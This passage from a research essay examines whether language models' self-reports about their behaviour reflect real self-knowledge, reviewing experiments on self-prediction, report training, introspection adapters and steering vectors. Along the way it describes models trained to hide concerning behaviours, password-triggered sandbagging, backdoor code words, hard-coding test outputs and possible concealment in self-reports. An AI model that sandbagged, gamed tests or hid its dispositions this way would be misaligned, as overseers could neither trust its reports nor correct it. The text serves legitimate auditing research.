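The .35 for other models' answers overstates the case against self-knowledge because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors, while the .24 comes from one model at a time. For a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against its own behaviour and then against each of the other models'. The answers correlated .27 with the model's own behaviour and .25 with another model's.

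Models gained no special benefit from seeing their own past behaviour either. On average, a model given its own record predicted its remaining behaviour with a correlation of .24, and a model given another model's record predicted that model's behaviour with a correlation of .25.

### Whether the generic answer is really generic

A model might answer a question about AI agents in general by working out what it would do and assuming that others are similar. Its answers about itself and about AI agents in general would then be equally accurate, even if both drew on self-simulation.

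Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact exam questions and asked them to predict how a named model would do. The predictions correlated .21 with the named model's results and .28 with the predicting model's own. A model's own attempt at the questions seems to have influenced its prediction, whichever model it was asked about. This result came from the conditions they used for tuning, and the advantage for exam questions almost disappeared in the final test.

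The generic question still described the situation to the model as "you", which might have led it to imagine itself there, so they also rewrote the descriptions in the third person. With the exact test questions, six models then scored .37 when asked about themselves and .38 when asked about a typical assistant. Even with this change, a model could still use itself as its example of a typical assistant.

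A further analysis avoids much of this difficulty. For each condition, Blandfort and Pawar subtracted a model's answer about AI agents from its answer about itself, then checked whether the result correlated with the difference between the model's behaviour and the other models' average. If a model gives in unusually often on law questions, and the word "you" prompts it to use knowledge about itself, its answer about itself should be higher than its answer about AI agents on law in particular. In four versions of the test, the correlations ranged from −.03 to .05, and none differed reliably from zero. So even if self-simulation contributes to both answers, asking about "you" adds nothing specific to the model.

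### When there is little to know about oneself

Almost all models find some exam subjects harder than others, and mostly the same ones. A model with perfect knowledge of its own accuracy would then make nearly the same predictions as one that knew only how models do in general. To find out how far this applies to each behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share:

share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

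Here r_pool is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach. A squared correlation is the proportion of variation accounted for, so r_pool² is the proportion that the other models' behaviour accounts for, and c² is the proportion that isn't noise. The ratio r_pool²/c² is therefore the share of the predictable variation that the model has in common with the others, and the rest is specific to the model.

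Suppose a model's sycophancy across subjects correlates .60 with the other models' average, and the noise ceiling is .90. Dividing .60 by .90 gives .67, and squaring that gives .44, the share of the predictable variation that the model has in common with the others. The remaining .56 is specific to the model, and general knowledge of language models can't account for it.

For exam accuracy, the share is about .04, so the other models' average already reaches about 98% of the ceiling. The tie between .43 and .40 in the table is therefore almost no evidence about self-knowledge, because it would be very hard for a model to show any. For breaking the airline's rules, the share is about .97, and someone who knew only how the other models behave would reach about 17% of the ceiling. A model that knew itself would have plenty of room to do better, so if a model did no better, that would be much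 stronger evidence that it lacked self-knowledge.

The airline test is also one of the weakest tests in other respects. Each model had only seven scored conditions, and a correlation between two unrelated sets of seven numbers can easily reach .5 by chance. The models also saw only the opening state of a conversation that could run to 40 steps, in which a simulated customer kept pressing them to break the rules. A model could predict exactly how it would respond to each kind of pressure and still fail to predict which kinds the customer would apply. The same problem affects all four tests in which models act as agents, using tools or responding to a threat over a longer scenario.

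*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that models have little basis for such forecasts. People have watched themselves in many situations, but there is little written record of how language models act as agents. If so, general knowledge should fail here too, and a low score doesn't show which kind of knowledge a model lacks. In the table, asking about "you" scores .20 higher than asking the generic question on both airline behaviours. But other models' answers about themselves predict the model's behaviour about as well as its own answers do, so this gap isn't good evidence of self-knowledge.

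The applicant test is more informative because it has a model-specific share of .76 and 33 conditions, and the models had access to everything their decisions depended on. Their answers about themselves scored .26, the same as their answers about AI agents in general.

General knowledge less easily explains one result on this test. Blandfort and Pawar calculated how well a model's predictions correlated with its behaviour after removing whatever the other models' behaviour could predict. The remaining correlation was .15 for the applicant test, .21 for sycophancy and .12 over all nine behaviours, and all three were reliably above zero. The models' answers therefore contain a little information that the other models' average behaviour lacks. That information might be self-knowledge, or it might come from reading the test questions carefully, which another model could do just as well. The near-tie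 between .27 and .25 makes the second explanation more likely.

### Descriptions that differ between models

All of these scores measure whether a model can identify which situations bring out a behaviour in it. A model could fail at that and still correctly describe itself as, say, more long-winded than other models.

Questionnaires given to many models test this kind of knowledge, with poor results. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, the models that reported the most of a trait often did not show the most of it. Contreras found that 25 models described themselves consistently on five traits when he repeated the questions, but their descriptions barely tracked people's ratings of their behaviour.

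General knowledge alone doesn't explain why the models describe themselves differently. Each developer trains its assistant towards a particular character, and a model may have learned to describe that character whether or not it behaves that way. Contreras did find one sign of a shared view, on responsiveness, where the models' self-descriptions correlated .53 with ratings by other language models and only .18 with ratings by people. Language models may share a mistaken idea of what a responsive assistant looks like.

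*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that questions about a specific behaviour predict it much better than broad personality tests do, provided that the model answers them in the same session in which it acts. Within that session, the model can see its stated intention and may act to match it. The intention would then predict the behaviour even if the model knew nothing about itself beforehand.

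### A more flattering answer

Models do answer differently when asked about "you" rather than about AI agents in general. On the six behaviours where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for agents in general. When they could see the exact test questions, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than other agents. Blandfort and Pawar did this analysis after seeing the test results, so it doesn't confirm a prediction made in advance.

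Much of the difference comes from answers of exactly zero. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment on wording, 72% of answers were zero when models were given a description and asked about themselves, compared with 49% when only the subject of the final question changed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models treat "would you?" as a request for a statement of policy ("I would not"), but treat a question about other agents as a request to estimate how often something happens. Spelling out the bad behaviour made the denials stronger. One Gemini model's average estimate of how often it would pick a wrong answer for points fell from 75% to 0% when the prompt explained that the test measured this behaviour.

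Perhaps the models know how they behave and won't admit it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model says only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, so no single answer is an admission. Researchers then compare its totals for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour. The resulting estimates had a correlation of .00 with behaviour. Asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time raised one model's correlation to .47 on the forbidden-tool test, but it didn't work on the other models. Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from concealment.

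The more flattering answer can be the more accurate one. From a description, the models' estimates of how often they themselves would pick a wrong answer to earn points were 2 percentage points too low on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 too high. Across all nine behaviours, the typical size of the error was 25 percentage points for questions about "you" and 27 for questions about AI agents. The generic question is less biased mainly because its errors go in both directions and partly cancel, which helps when estimating an average over many behaviours but not when estimating a single one.

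Other experiments have found similarly flattering self-reports. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% of the scale on average and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, although a rating and a rate of choices aren't strictly comparable. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) describes a game in which most models treated opponents described as "like you" as slightly more rational than other AI models.

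Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that four widely used models strongly favoured themselves in word-association tasks, and that the preference depended on which model they identified as. This bias requires no self-knowledge, because a model can favour whichever model it identifies as, just as it can favour a brand name.

### Larger models

On the four text-only tests where Blandfort and Pawar could compare frontier models with smaller ones, the frontier models' self-reports from a description were .02 more accurate, with an interval from −.12 to +.17. That interval includes a modest improvement, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of size. Across all twelve set-ups, models that were more accurate on exam questions tended to give better self-reports (r = .48), but with so few models this could be chance.

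Brief reasoning made two of the three frontier models better at predicting their own behaviour from the exact test questions. Their answers about AI agents in general improved as well, so the improvement was not in their knowledge of themselves.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied a narrower kind of self-knowledge, whether models can predict which tasks they will succeed at. Most models did better than chance, but all were overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at these predictions, except among the Claude models. Because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, that improvement could come from a better sense of which tasks are generally difficult.

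### Training on a model's own record

These findings concern models that had not been trained to report on themselves. To test what such training adds, Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour.

The main experiment tested models' reports of their habit of saying "yes" whatever the question. This habit makes a good test because it barely correlates between models, so knowing how models behave in general is little help in predicting it. On new categories of question, the correlation between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reports about its habit and its actual habit rose from −.17 before training to about .7 after.

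Another version trained the models only on how they differed from a typical language model. Each was asked how many more or fewer times it would answer "yes" than the typical model would, and the correct answer was a number such as −17. On new categories, the correlation between reported and actual habits rose from .47 to .84 for Llama and from −.12 to .58 for DeepSeek. General knowledge of AI assistants can't account for these gains. But the models may have learned only which kinds of question go with which rates, which another model could learn from the same records.

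The training changed the behaviour itself, more in some models than in others. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's reports correlated .95 with its behaviour before training and .85 with its new behaviour. Gemma-4-31B's behaviour changed less than half as much, and its reports matched its old and new behaviour about equally well. One could measure the behaviour again and retrain, but each round would shift it a little further.

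The gains did not generalise far. Gemma's self-reports about how it treats applicants became much more accurate, rising by .41, but its self-reports about sycophancy fell from −.11 to −.34. Fine-tuning had also made Gemma's behaviour more like that of other models, so their average predicted its treatment of applicants better too, by .12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of about .29 that might be specific to Gemma. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict single answers instead, the same subtraction removed essentially the whole gain on applicants.

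If a model describes itself by describing AI assistants in general, its self-reports become more accurate when its behaviour becomes more typical, even if the reports don't change. A study that finds transfer to untrained behaviours should therefore check whether other models' behaviour has also become a better predictor of the model's own.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, obtained somewhat wider transfer by rewarding models for correctly predicting their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. Even strong models get such questions wrong. GPT-5.5 predicted that adding a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem would not change its answer, but the answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. A model would make this mistake if it relied on the general idea that capable models aren't fooled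 by such statements.

Zeng and colleagues give credit only for accuracy above that of a simple rule, such as always predicting the model's most common outcome. But someone who knew which kinds of misleading statements fool language models would also beat the rule, and Zeng and colleagues say their test doesn't separate this general knowledge from access to the model's own workings.

Comparing a model's self-predictions with those of other models trained on the same records is a stricter test, and the results so far conflict. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the other models predicted a model's behaviour as well as it predicted its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations help predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do.

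### Random weights and familiar characters

General knowledge can't explain accurate reports of the random weights that Plunkett and colleagues instilled, because the base models could not guess them. Report training then improved the reports on characters left out of that training. Those characters' weights were just as random, so better general knowledge can't explain the improvement either.

The native weights are different, because common sense may guide both the choices and the reports. Another model trained on the same books would probably make similar choices of cereal for Jean Valjean and report similar weights. The relevant general knowledge is then mostly about people and fictional characters, although knowing how language models usually play such characters would help too.

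General knowledge of language models could explain the starting correlations. It could perhaps also explain the rise to about .70, if report training taught the models to translate their common-sense guesses into numbers more accurately. The rise is unlikely to have come from the models becoming more typical, because Plunkett and colleagues appear to have measured the native choices before the report training.

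The success with random weights shows that a model can report something that general knowledge doesn't contain, at least after fine-tuning has put it in the model. The same model may still use common sense when that already gives a reasonable answer, so the result doesn't rule out general knowledge as the explanation for other accurate self-reports.

Plunkett and colleagues' data may already be enough to test whether general knowledge explains the reports. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made choices for the same hundred new characters, so one could calculate how closely their native weights agree, and from that how much of the weights is specific to each model. If that share is very small, we can learn little about self-knowledge from the rise to .70. If it is large enough, one could compare each model's reports with the other's weights. Reports that fit both models' weights equally well would suggest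 general knowledge. If report training instead made each model's reports fit its own weights better than the other's, general knowledge shared by the two models could not explain the difference.

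## Learning a template for reports

Report training may teach a model what a good self-report looks like without teaching it anything about itself. Someone who has read fifty annual self-appraisals could write a plausible one for a colleague they have never met, and some of it would be true. A model could likewise learn a reporting template, a form or typical content that stays the same whichever model the report describes.

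Plunkett and colleagues used only fifty examples in each run of report training. A model could easily learn a report format from fifty examples, but that is very few for learning a new way to introspect. They may also be enough to bring out an introspective ability the model already has, so the small number is consistent with either explanation.

### How a template can raise scores

Before report training, a model may refuse to answer, add an explanation or leave out an attribute. If experimenters count such answers as wrong, learning the answer format alone will raise the score. Plunkett and colleagues instead dropped invalid answers and averaged the valid ones, so better formatting could help only by giving them more answers to average.

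A model can also learn to use the scale consistently. A correlation doesn't depend on the scale if the model uses the same one throughout, but Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights of all their characters, so using different scales for different characters could lower their correlation. Suppose two characters both have weights of 80, 40, 0, −40 and −80. A model reports the first character's weights exactly, but gives 8, 4, 0, −4 and −8 for the second. The correlation is 1 for each character separately but only .77 for the ten weights together. Training the model to use the whole scale every time would raise the pooled correlation to 1, even though the model already had the proportions right before training.

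Learning typical values helps on some tests but not others. If most models give in to users about 30% of the time, a model can learn to answer 30% whenever it is asked how often it gives in. This will lower its average error, even on exam subjects left out of training, but it won't improve its correlation across subjects, because the model gives the same answer for all of them. With random weights, the typical value isn't useful because the weights average about zero for every attribute.

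Report training may have taught models to rely less on common sense, but that can't explain why their reports about native weights improved. An untrained model's reports probably lean towards ordinary tastes, such as a liking for quiet rooms, and about half of the correct answers in the training contradict those tastes. Learning to rely less on common sense would therefore improve reports about other instilled weights. But native weights probably follow common sense, so reports about them should have got worse.

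When the report is a description in words, the most useful habit a model can learn is to admit to a quirk. Chat models asked about their peculiarities tend to say that they are helpful and honest, which is never the right answer if every model in the test has a hidden quirk. Report training may teach a model to always name some quirk, and it may also teach the model which kinds experimenters like to instil, such as an obsession with one topic or deliberate mistakes that stop when the user gives a password.

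Lenient scoring makes this habit more valuable. Suppose any one response has a 1% chance of matching the model's quirk by luck, and the experimenters count a success if at least one of 100 independent responses matches:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The reporter would succeed on 63% of models without any information about them. Testing it on new models doesn't prevent this, because the new quirks come from the same kind of experimenter.

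### Shuffling the correct answers

A shuffled-label control measures how much of a gain depends on the match between each question and its own answer. For Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, it would work like this:

1. Start with a copy of the model that has learned the characters' tastes but has had no report training.
2. Take the fifty report questions and their fifty sets of correct numbers, and deal the numbers out again at random so that no question keeps its own. The question about Macbeth's flats might now come with the weights for Thor's refrigerators.
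3. Train the copy on these pairs, with every other setting the same as in the original report training.
4. Ask both versions about the same new characters, and compare each version's reports with the weights it acts on.

The shuffled version is trained on the same questions, format and numbers as the original, so it can learn any template the original could. But the reports in its training data don't match its preferences, so it can't learn from them to report those preferences accurately.

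In this table, the scores before report training and after correctly paired training are GPT-4o's real scores for native weights. The scores after shuffled training are invented.

| | Mostly template | Mostly correct pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Before report training | .46 | .46 |
| After training on shuffled reports | .68 | .48 |
| After training on correctly paired reports | .71 | .71 |
| Gain without correct pairing | .22 | .02 |
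| Further gain from correct pairing | .03 | .23 |

A difference of .03 could easily be due to chance, and a single shuffle might give an unusual result, so the experimenters should repeat the shuffle. *ReplayLens* (2026), which uses a similar control to study how AI agents learn from past outcomes, includes five shuffled runs.

A model that scores .68 after training on shuffled, wrong answers did not need correct ones to get most of the way to the score they produce. A low score after shuffling is harder to interpret, because wrong answers may damage reports that were sound. The untrained model could already describe its preferences moderately well, and shuffled training discourages it from using that knowledge.

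If the template alone would have added .20 but the wrong answers lowered the score by .18, the shuffled model would score .48. The experimenters would then credit correct pairing with .23 of the gain when it contributed only .05. They could easily miss the damage, which would have been obvious if the score had fallen below .46.

How much harm wrong answers do seems to depend on the task. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), researchers gave audio models a prompt containing example recordings with shuffled answers. The models kept to the answer format as reliably as with correct examples. They recognised emotions in speech about as well as before, but their transcriptions got noticeably worse. Fine-tuning on wrong answers changes the model itself, so it could do more harm than wrong examples in a prompt. (Shuffling the labels for a probe, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*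 (2026), carries no such risk, because it retrains only the probe.)

### Controls that do less damage

Format-only training avoids teaching the model anything false about itself. An experimenter could put five weights in the prompt and train the model only to copy them out in the required format, using the whole scale. If its self-reports then improved as much as they do after real report training, learning the format and the scale would be enough to explain the gain.

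An average-profile control needs no further training. The experimenter replaces each report with the average of the trained model's reports on comparable questions and scores that. The equivalent for descriptions of quirks is to score the reporter's description of one model against another model's behaviour. If the substitutes score as well as the real reports, the reports contain nothing specific to the model they describe.

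The experimenter can also apply the trained reporter to a model that lacks the behaviour. A good reporter should stop reporting the behaviour, whereas one that follows a template will continue. With Plunkett and colleagues' design, one could vary this test by giving the original GPT-4o, which never learned the characters' random tastes, the same fifty report examples and testing it on the native weights. The answers in those examples would be roughly true of the preference-trained model and arbitrary for the original. If both models improved equally, the truth of the answers could not explain the improvement. As with shuffling, a smaller improvement in the original model might only mean that the arbitrary answers had harmed it.

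No published study of self-report training appears to have run a shuffled-label control. Studies of whether models notice changes to their internal states also rarely use several controls together. Ferrara knew of no earlier design that combined sham trials, random changes of matched size and a text-only observer with a model fine-tuned to succeed at the task.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) came closest in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a certain code word, then trained an adapter to make the model describe this behaviour. One part of the adapter's training had the model continue openings like "Yes, one unusual thing about my replies is", which don't mention French. Another part pushed the model's hidden states towards the direction that distinguished its fine-tuning prompts from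 ordinary ones.

With the full training, 16.6% of responses correctly described the habit in coherent English. Without the push towards the behaviour, the model still learned to write in the style of a confession, but only 4.8% of its responses were correct. When Kutsyk and Zieliński instead pushed the hidden states in a random direction, none of 500 responses was correct. This was worse than no push, so a wrong target can prevent reports that would otherwise have been correct.

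The gap between 4.8% and 16.6% is uncertain, because the full method's score ranged from 1.8% to 35.2% with small changes to one training setting. Unlike ordinary report training, the adapter's training also included no correct reports.

Blandfort and Pawar provide indirect evidence that learning a number format alone may not make self-reports much more accurate. They trained models to answer with a rate out of 100, but in the main tests the average correlation between the models' self-reports and their behaviour rose only slightly, from .03 to .07 for Gemma, from .06 to .08 for Llama and from .02 to .06 for DeepSeek. These correlations depend on ranking situations within one kind of behaviour, and a template can't provide that ranking. A template might have more effect on a pooled correlation like Plunkett and colleagues'.

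### One reporter for many models

The template explanation is easier to test if a single reporter has to describe many models in answer to the same question. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed such a method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each to bring up a different topic, such as the NBA, only when the prompt began with the right code. They trained one adapter on 4,660 of these versions, always with the question "What topic were you trained on?", and tested it on the other 100.

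On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The question was always the same, so a template would have produced the same mixture of topics for every fine-tuned version and would rarely have named the right one. The topic names must have come from the fine-tuned versions.

However, the adapter had learned to report only one kind of fact. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to give the headline behind a set of news stories on which they had fine-tuned a model. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, both close to the scores without an adapter. A second language model rewrote the answers into the right form, so a wrong format doesn't explain the failure. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret codes, it got none of 100 right on any of five base models.

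*Introspection Adapters* builds on this method with larger models and eight categories of behaviour, from harmless obsessions to harmful role-play. The researchers tested one adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with concerning behaviours that their makers had trained them not to admit. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behaviour at least once.

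This count is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 56 models share only 14 behaviours, each instilled in four ways, and a model counted as a success if the adapter described it correctly once. An adapter that went through all 14 behaviours for every model would therefore score 56 out of 56. It would be more informative to know how often the adapter attributed each behaviour to models that lacked it.

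The researchers also gave the adapter to an AI investigator, which questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. At least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Investigators with other tools also had ten guesses, so the number of guesses doesn't explain the adapter's lead. But an adapter that suggested the usual kinds of misbehaviour could improve an investigator's guesses.

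There is good evidence that the adapters learn which kinds of behaviour to expect. On Qwen3-14B, an adapter trained on seven categories correctly described 64.4% of new behaviours from those categories, but only about 10% of the behaviours in AuditBench. Adding harmless role-play to the training of Llama adapters lowered their rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapters less likely to report anything harmful.

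### Old behaviours and false confessions

The experiment closest to reporting native dispositions began with two models that each already had an AuditBench behaviour. For each model, the researchers instilled other behaviours in copies of it and trained an adapter to report only those. They then attached the adapter to the starting model and asked about its behaviour. The two models reported their old behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses, and never did so without an adapter. When the researchers instilled the same behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%.

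Every copy had the old behaviour, but no correct report in the training mentioned it, so training somewhat discouraged reporting it, which makes even 8% interesting. But a comparison with no adapter can't show how much of the 8% or 10% came from a general tendency to confess. One of the behaviours was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the program. A model with an adapter might report something like this whether or not it was true. The missing control is to attach such an adapter to a model that doesn't cheat and count how often that model still reports cheating this way.

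The researchers did make this kind of comparison for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They attached an adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had helped train to sandbag. These models claimed to sandbag in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that did not sandbag. A template might therefore account for nearly half of the sandbagging models' claims, but not for the difference between the two groups.

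The content of the claims came largely from the adapter's training. The models typically said they would give wrong answers about some subject, such as current events, unless the user provided a password. Many models in the training set behaved like this, but the two sandbagging models did not. The researchers also warn that these two may have shared some incidental feature, such as a style of response, with the training set's sandbaggers. The researchers had no harmless models for comparison.

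To reduce invented reports, the researchers added a stage of preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two responses. They set aside 10% of the training models, had the adapter describe them and used another language model to score the descriptions from 1 to 10. The preferred description had to score at least 7 and at least 2 points more than the rejected one. In other pairs, the preferred response was the true description and the rejected one described an unrelated behaviour.

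The last kind of pair discourages reliance on a template, because both descriptions have the right form but only one fits the model. The extra stage increased the rate of correct reports, most clearly on AuditBench and on models with harmful behaviours hidden among harmless ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar result for models that had to detect concepts injected into their hidden states. After supervised fine-tuning, an OLMo model often claimed to detect a concept but could not tell real injections from sham trials. It began to tell them apart only after preference training.

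The adapters still invented many behaviours, especially when the researchers attached them to the original model, which had no instilled quirk. The training method may help explain this. Under the scoring guide, a bland answer such as "I try to be helpful" earned about 3 points, too few for it ever to be the preferred response, so training never rewarded a model for saying it had nothing unusual to report. The training also included some models that had failed to learn their assigned behaviour, and taught the adapter to report that behaviour anyway.

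Another version of the adapter, which was also trained to answer yes-or-no questions, did better. More than 90% of its answers about whether a model had a particular behaviour were correct. Always answering yes could not produce that score if enough of the questions described behaviours the model did not have.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the published Qwen3-14B adapter on eight fine-tuned models. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers was right. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that slipped French phrases into its replies. It succeeded on no questions for a model that switched entirely to French, and at least 99% of the answers for that model confidently described a wrong behaviour. Across all eight models, 59% of answers did.

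One of the eight had no hidden behaviour and had only learned to give somewhat more thorough answers. It mentioned this on 55% of questions without the adapter and 36% with it. Most of its wrong answers with the adapter described invented quirks.

The perfect score for French phrases may be misleading, because that model was probably in the adapter's training set, though Kutsyk and Zieliński could not confirm this. When they instilled the same behaviour with different fine-tuning settings, the success rate fell from 100% to 10%. The adapter's success seems to depend partly on the fine-tuning settings, not only on the behaviour the model learned.

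### What the model contributes

A report can be specific to a model and still rely on something incidental. If all of a model's fine-tuning data mentions tidal pools, for example, the topic may leave traces in how the model processes any text, and an adapter could name the topic from those traces alone. *Introspection Adapters* describes steps meant to prevent this in the training models. In one category, only 6% to 15% of the fine-tuning examples showed the quirk. In another, the quirk appeared only after a particular trigger, and the researchers added a thousand ordinary replies to prompts with the wrong trigger. They also removed responses that openly described the behaviour.

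These precautions were weaker for models with a simple decision rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home. The researchers rewrote the responses to remove explicit mentions of the rule, but added no ordinary examples. Some of the report questions also named the task, so a reader could have guessed a likely rule from the wording.

Very small adapters help show what the adapter and the fine-tuned model each contribute to a report. On Qwen3-14B, the researchers replaced the full adapter with a single vector, the same for every fine-tuned model, which they added to the hidden states at one layer. Correct reports became 2.38 times as frequent as without it. One vector can hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours. It more likely makes a model readier to talk about its peculiarities, while the fine-tuned model provides the details.

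Atkinson and colleagues found that a model can accurately report instilled weights without being taught a template for reports. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on the characters' choices and tested its reports during training. Between training steps 1,000 and 3,000, the correlation between its learned and intended weights rose from .82 to .92, while the correlation between its reports and its learned weights rose from .25 to .83. The training data contained no reports, so the model could not have learned from it what a good report looks like. A template could still explain some of the accuracy that GPT-4o gained from report training when reporting its native weights.

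## Storing a description along with the behaviour

Fine-tuning might give a model a true description of itself as a side effect. Training that makes a model choose risky bets may also make it more likely to say "I am risk-seeking". The statement would then be correct even if whatever makes the model take risks played no part in producing it.

### Two causal structures

If the report is grounded, the training creates a disposition, which then produces both the choices and the report:

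training → disposition → choices and report

If the model has stored a description, the training affects the report by a separate path:

training → disposition → choices

training → report

Morris and Plunkett call the second structure causal bypassing, because the causal path to the report doesn't pass through the disposition. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't distinguish the two structures, since in both the choices change and the report changes to match. Using random preference weights doesn't solve this problem, because a model could store a description of those too.

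A stored description can be wrong in new situations. Suppose training on bets makes a model bold with money but leaves it cautious about medicines. If it has only stored "I am risk-seeking", it will describe itself wrongly when someone asks about medicines. A report that depends on how the model decides could be right about both money and medicines.

Training a model on choices could store a description of the model that never appears in the data. The training algorithm gets no feedback about the model's self-reports, but the adjustments that make the desired choices more probable can also change what the model says about itself. This is quite likely in a model trained on human writing, in which people who take large gambles often call themselves risk-takers.

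### Models that describe their own training

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested for such reports in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models on choices such as one between a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed reward. Some models learned to always take the risky option and others the safe one, but the data never labelled either option as risky. A model trained on the risky options answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries.

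Models trained to write insecure code could also describe what they had learned. So could models trained to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model has to get a user to say a particular word without saying it first or revealing its aim.

The models trained to play safe are a useful baseline because they learned from the same kind of question as the models trained to take risks. Practice with bets therefore can't explain why the two groups describe themselves differently. Also, neither group had examples of its choices in the prompt when it answered.

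Betley and colleagues acknowledge that these controls don't settle where the reports come from. The models might introspect when they answer, or the same training data might separately affect their behaviour and their reports. Plunkett and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

It is easy to imagine that training a behaviour also stores a one-word description of it, such as "risky". This sounds less plausible for Plunkett and colleagues' models, which would have needed to store 500 numbers, five for each of 100 characters. But learning to choose for Jason Bourne probably involves some internal association between Bourne, suction power and "less is better". A model could derive a rough number from that association, and it would then be hard to tell whether the association was a description of the preference or the preference itself.

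### One vector for choices and reports

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) investigated what the fine-tuning had changed. They repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and found that an adapter on a single layer worked as well as adapters on every layer.

They then compared what this adapter added to the model's internal activity on different texts. They used one of the training examples and an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions almost always lay along the same line, whichever text the model was reading. The adapter was therefore doing much the same job as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers v that an experimenter adds to a model's activations h:

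h′ = h + v

So Wang and colleagues left out the adapter and trained only a steering vector. They added it at one layer, to the last token before the answer, and adjusted its numbers until the model made the desired choices. The model then described its attitude to risk correctly about as often as it had with the adapter.

They propose that the original model already represents concepts such as risk, and that different parts of the network use these representations for different tasks. Fine-tuning would then strengthen the relevant representation, changing both the model's choices and its self-description. Some of the vectors seem to fit this idea. Under the logit lens, the words closest to the vector from a model trained to play safe included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Japanese words for "reduce", but also the unrelated word "clarinet".

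Lindsey takes the result as a sign that models' awareness of their dispositions comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. A good argument for this is that the training changed the vector only in ways that affected the choices, so the part that produces the correct report probably also affects behaviour. Nothing in the training would have favoured a separate description that had no influence on the choices.

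The result also fits an explanation that doesn't require introspection. An actor who gets a note saying "reckless" before playing a gambler might bet wildly on stage and, when asked about the character, say "reckless". The note would cause both, and he wouldn't need to observe how he was betting. Similarly, a vector that activates the concept of risk could make a model pick the risky option and answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety.

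Whether this counts as bypassing depends on which state the report is supposed to describe. The report depends on an active representation of risk, but the experiment doesn't show that it also depends on how the model weighs possible gains against possible losses.

Experimenters could test this by adding the vector and asking the model whether a typical bank manager, or another AI system, prefers risk. If the model describes everyone as risk-seeking, the vector has probably just made risk more prominent. If only its description of itself changes, the vector affects something more specific to the model.

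### How little it takes

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this work to insecure code and Make Me Say. They used the smallest possible adapter on one layer of the network. For an input x, such an adapter adds

b(a · x)

where a and b are two learned lists of numbers. The product a · x is a single number, so the text can change the strength of the addition but not the line along which it acts.

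The table shows the proportion of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour. The target words in Make Me Say were "ring" and "spring".

| Method | Risky bets | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapters on all layers | 1.00 | .82 | .72 | .68 |
| Smallest adapter, one layer | 1.00 | .85 | .66 | .56 |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | .76 | .64 | .53 |
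| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | .87 | .66 | .61 |

The extracted vector's success is less surprising if it came from the smallest adapter, which can only shift the model's activations along one line anyway. The directly trained vector is better evidence because it didn't start from an adapter. However, the scores only measure self-descriptions, not how much of the behaviour each vector produced.

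Some of the questions would also be easy for a model that merely represented the right word. One lists ten words, including "ring", and asks which one the model wants the user to say. A vector that makes "ring" more prominent could produce the right answer even if the model represents no aim. Asking which of the ten words the model wants the user to avoid would test this.

Bozoukov and colleagues also compared the vectors for risky bets and insecure code in one Qwen model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −.27 to .19 depending on how they obtained the vectors. When they used the vector for one behaviour and asked about the other, only 10% to 22% of the answers counted as correct self-descriptions. The reports therefore depend on which vector the model receives, and disturbing the model in an arbitrary way isn't enough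 to produce them.

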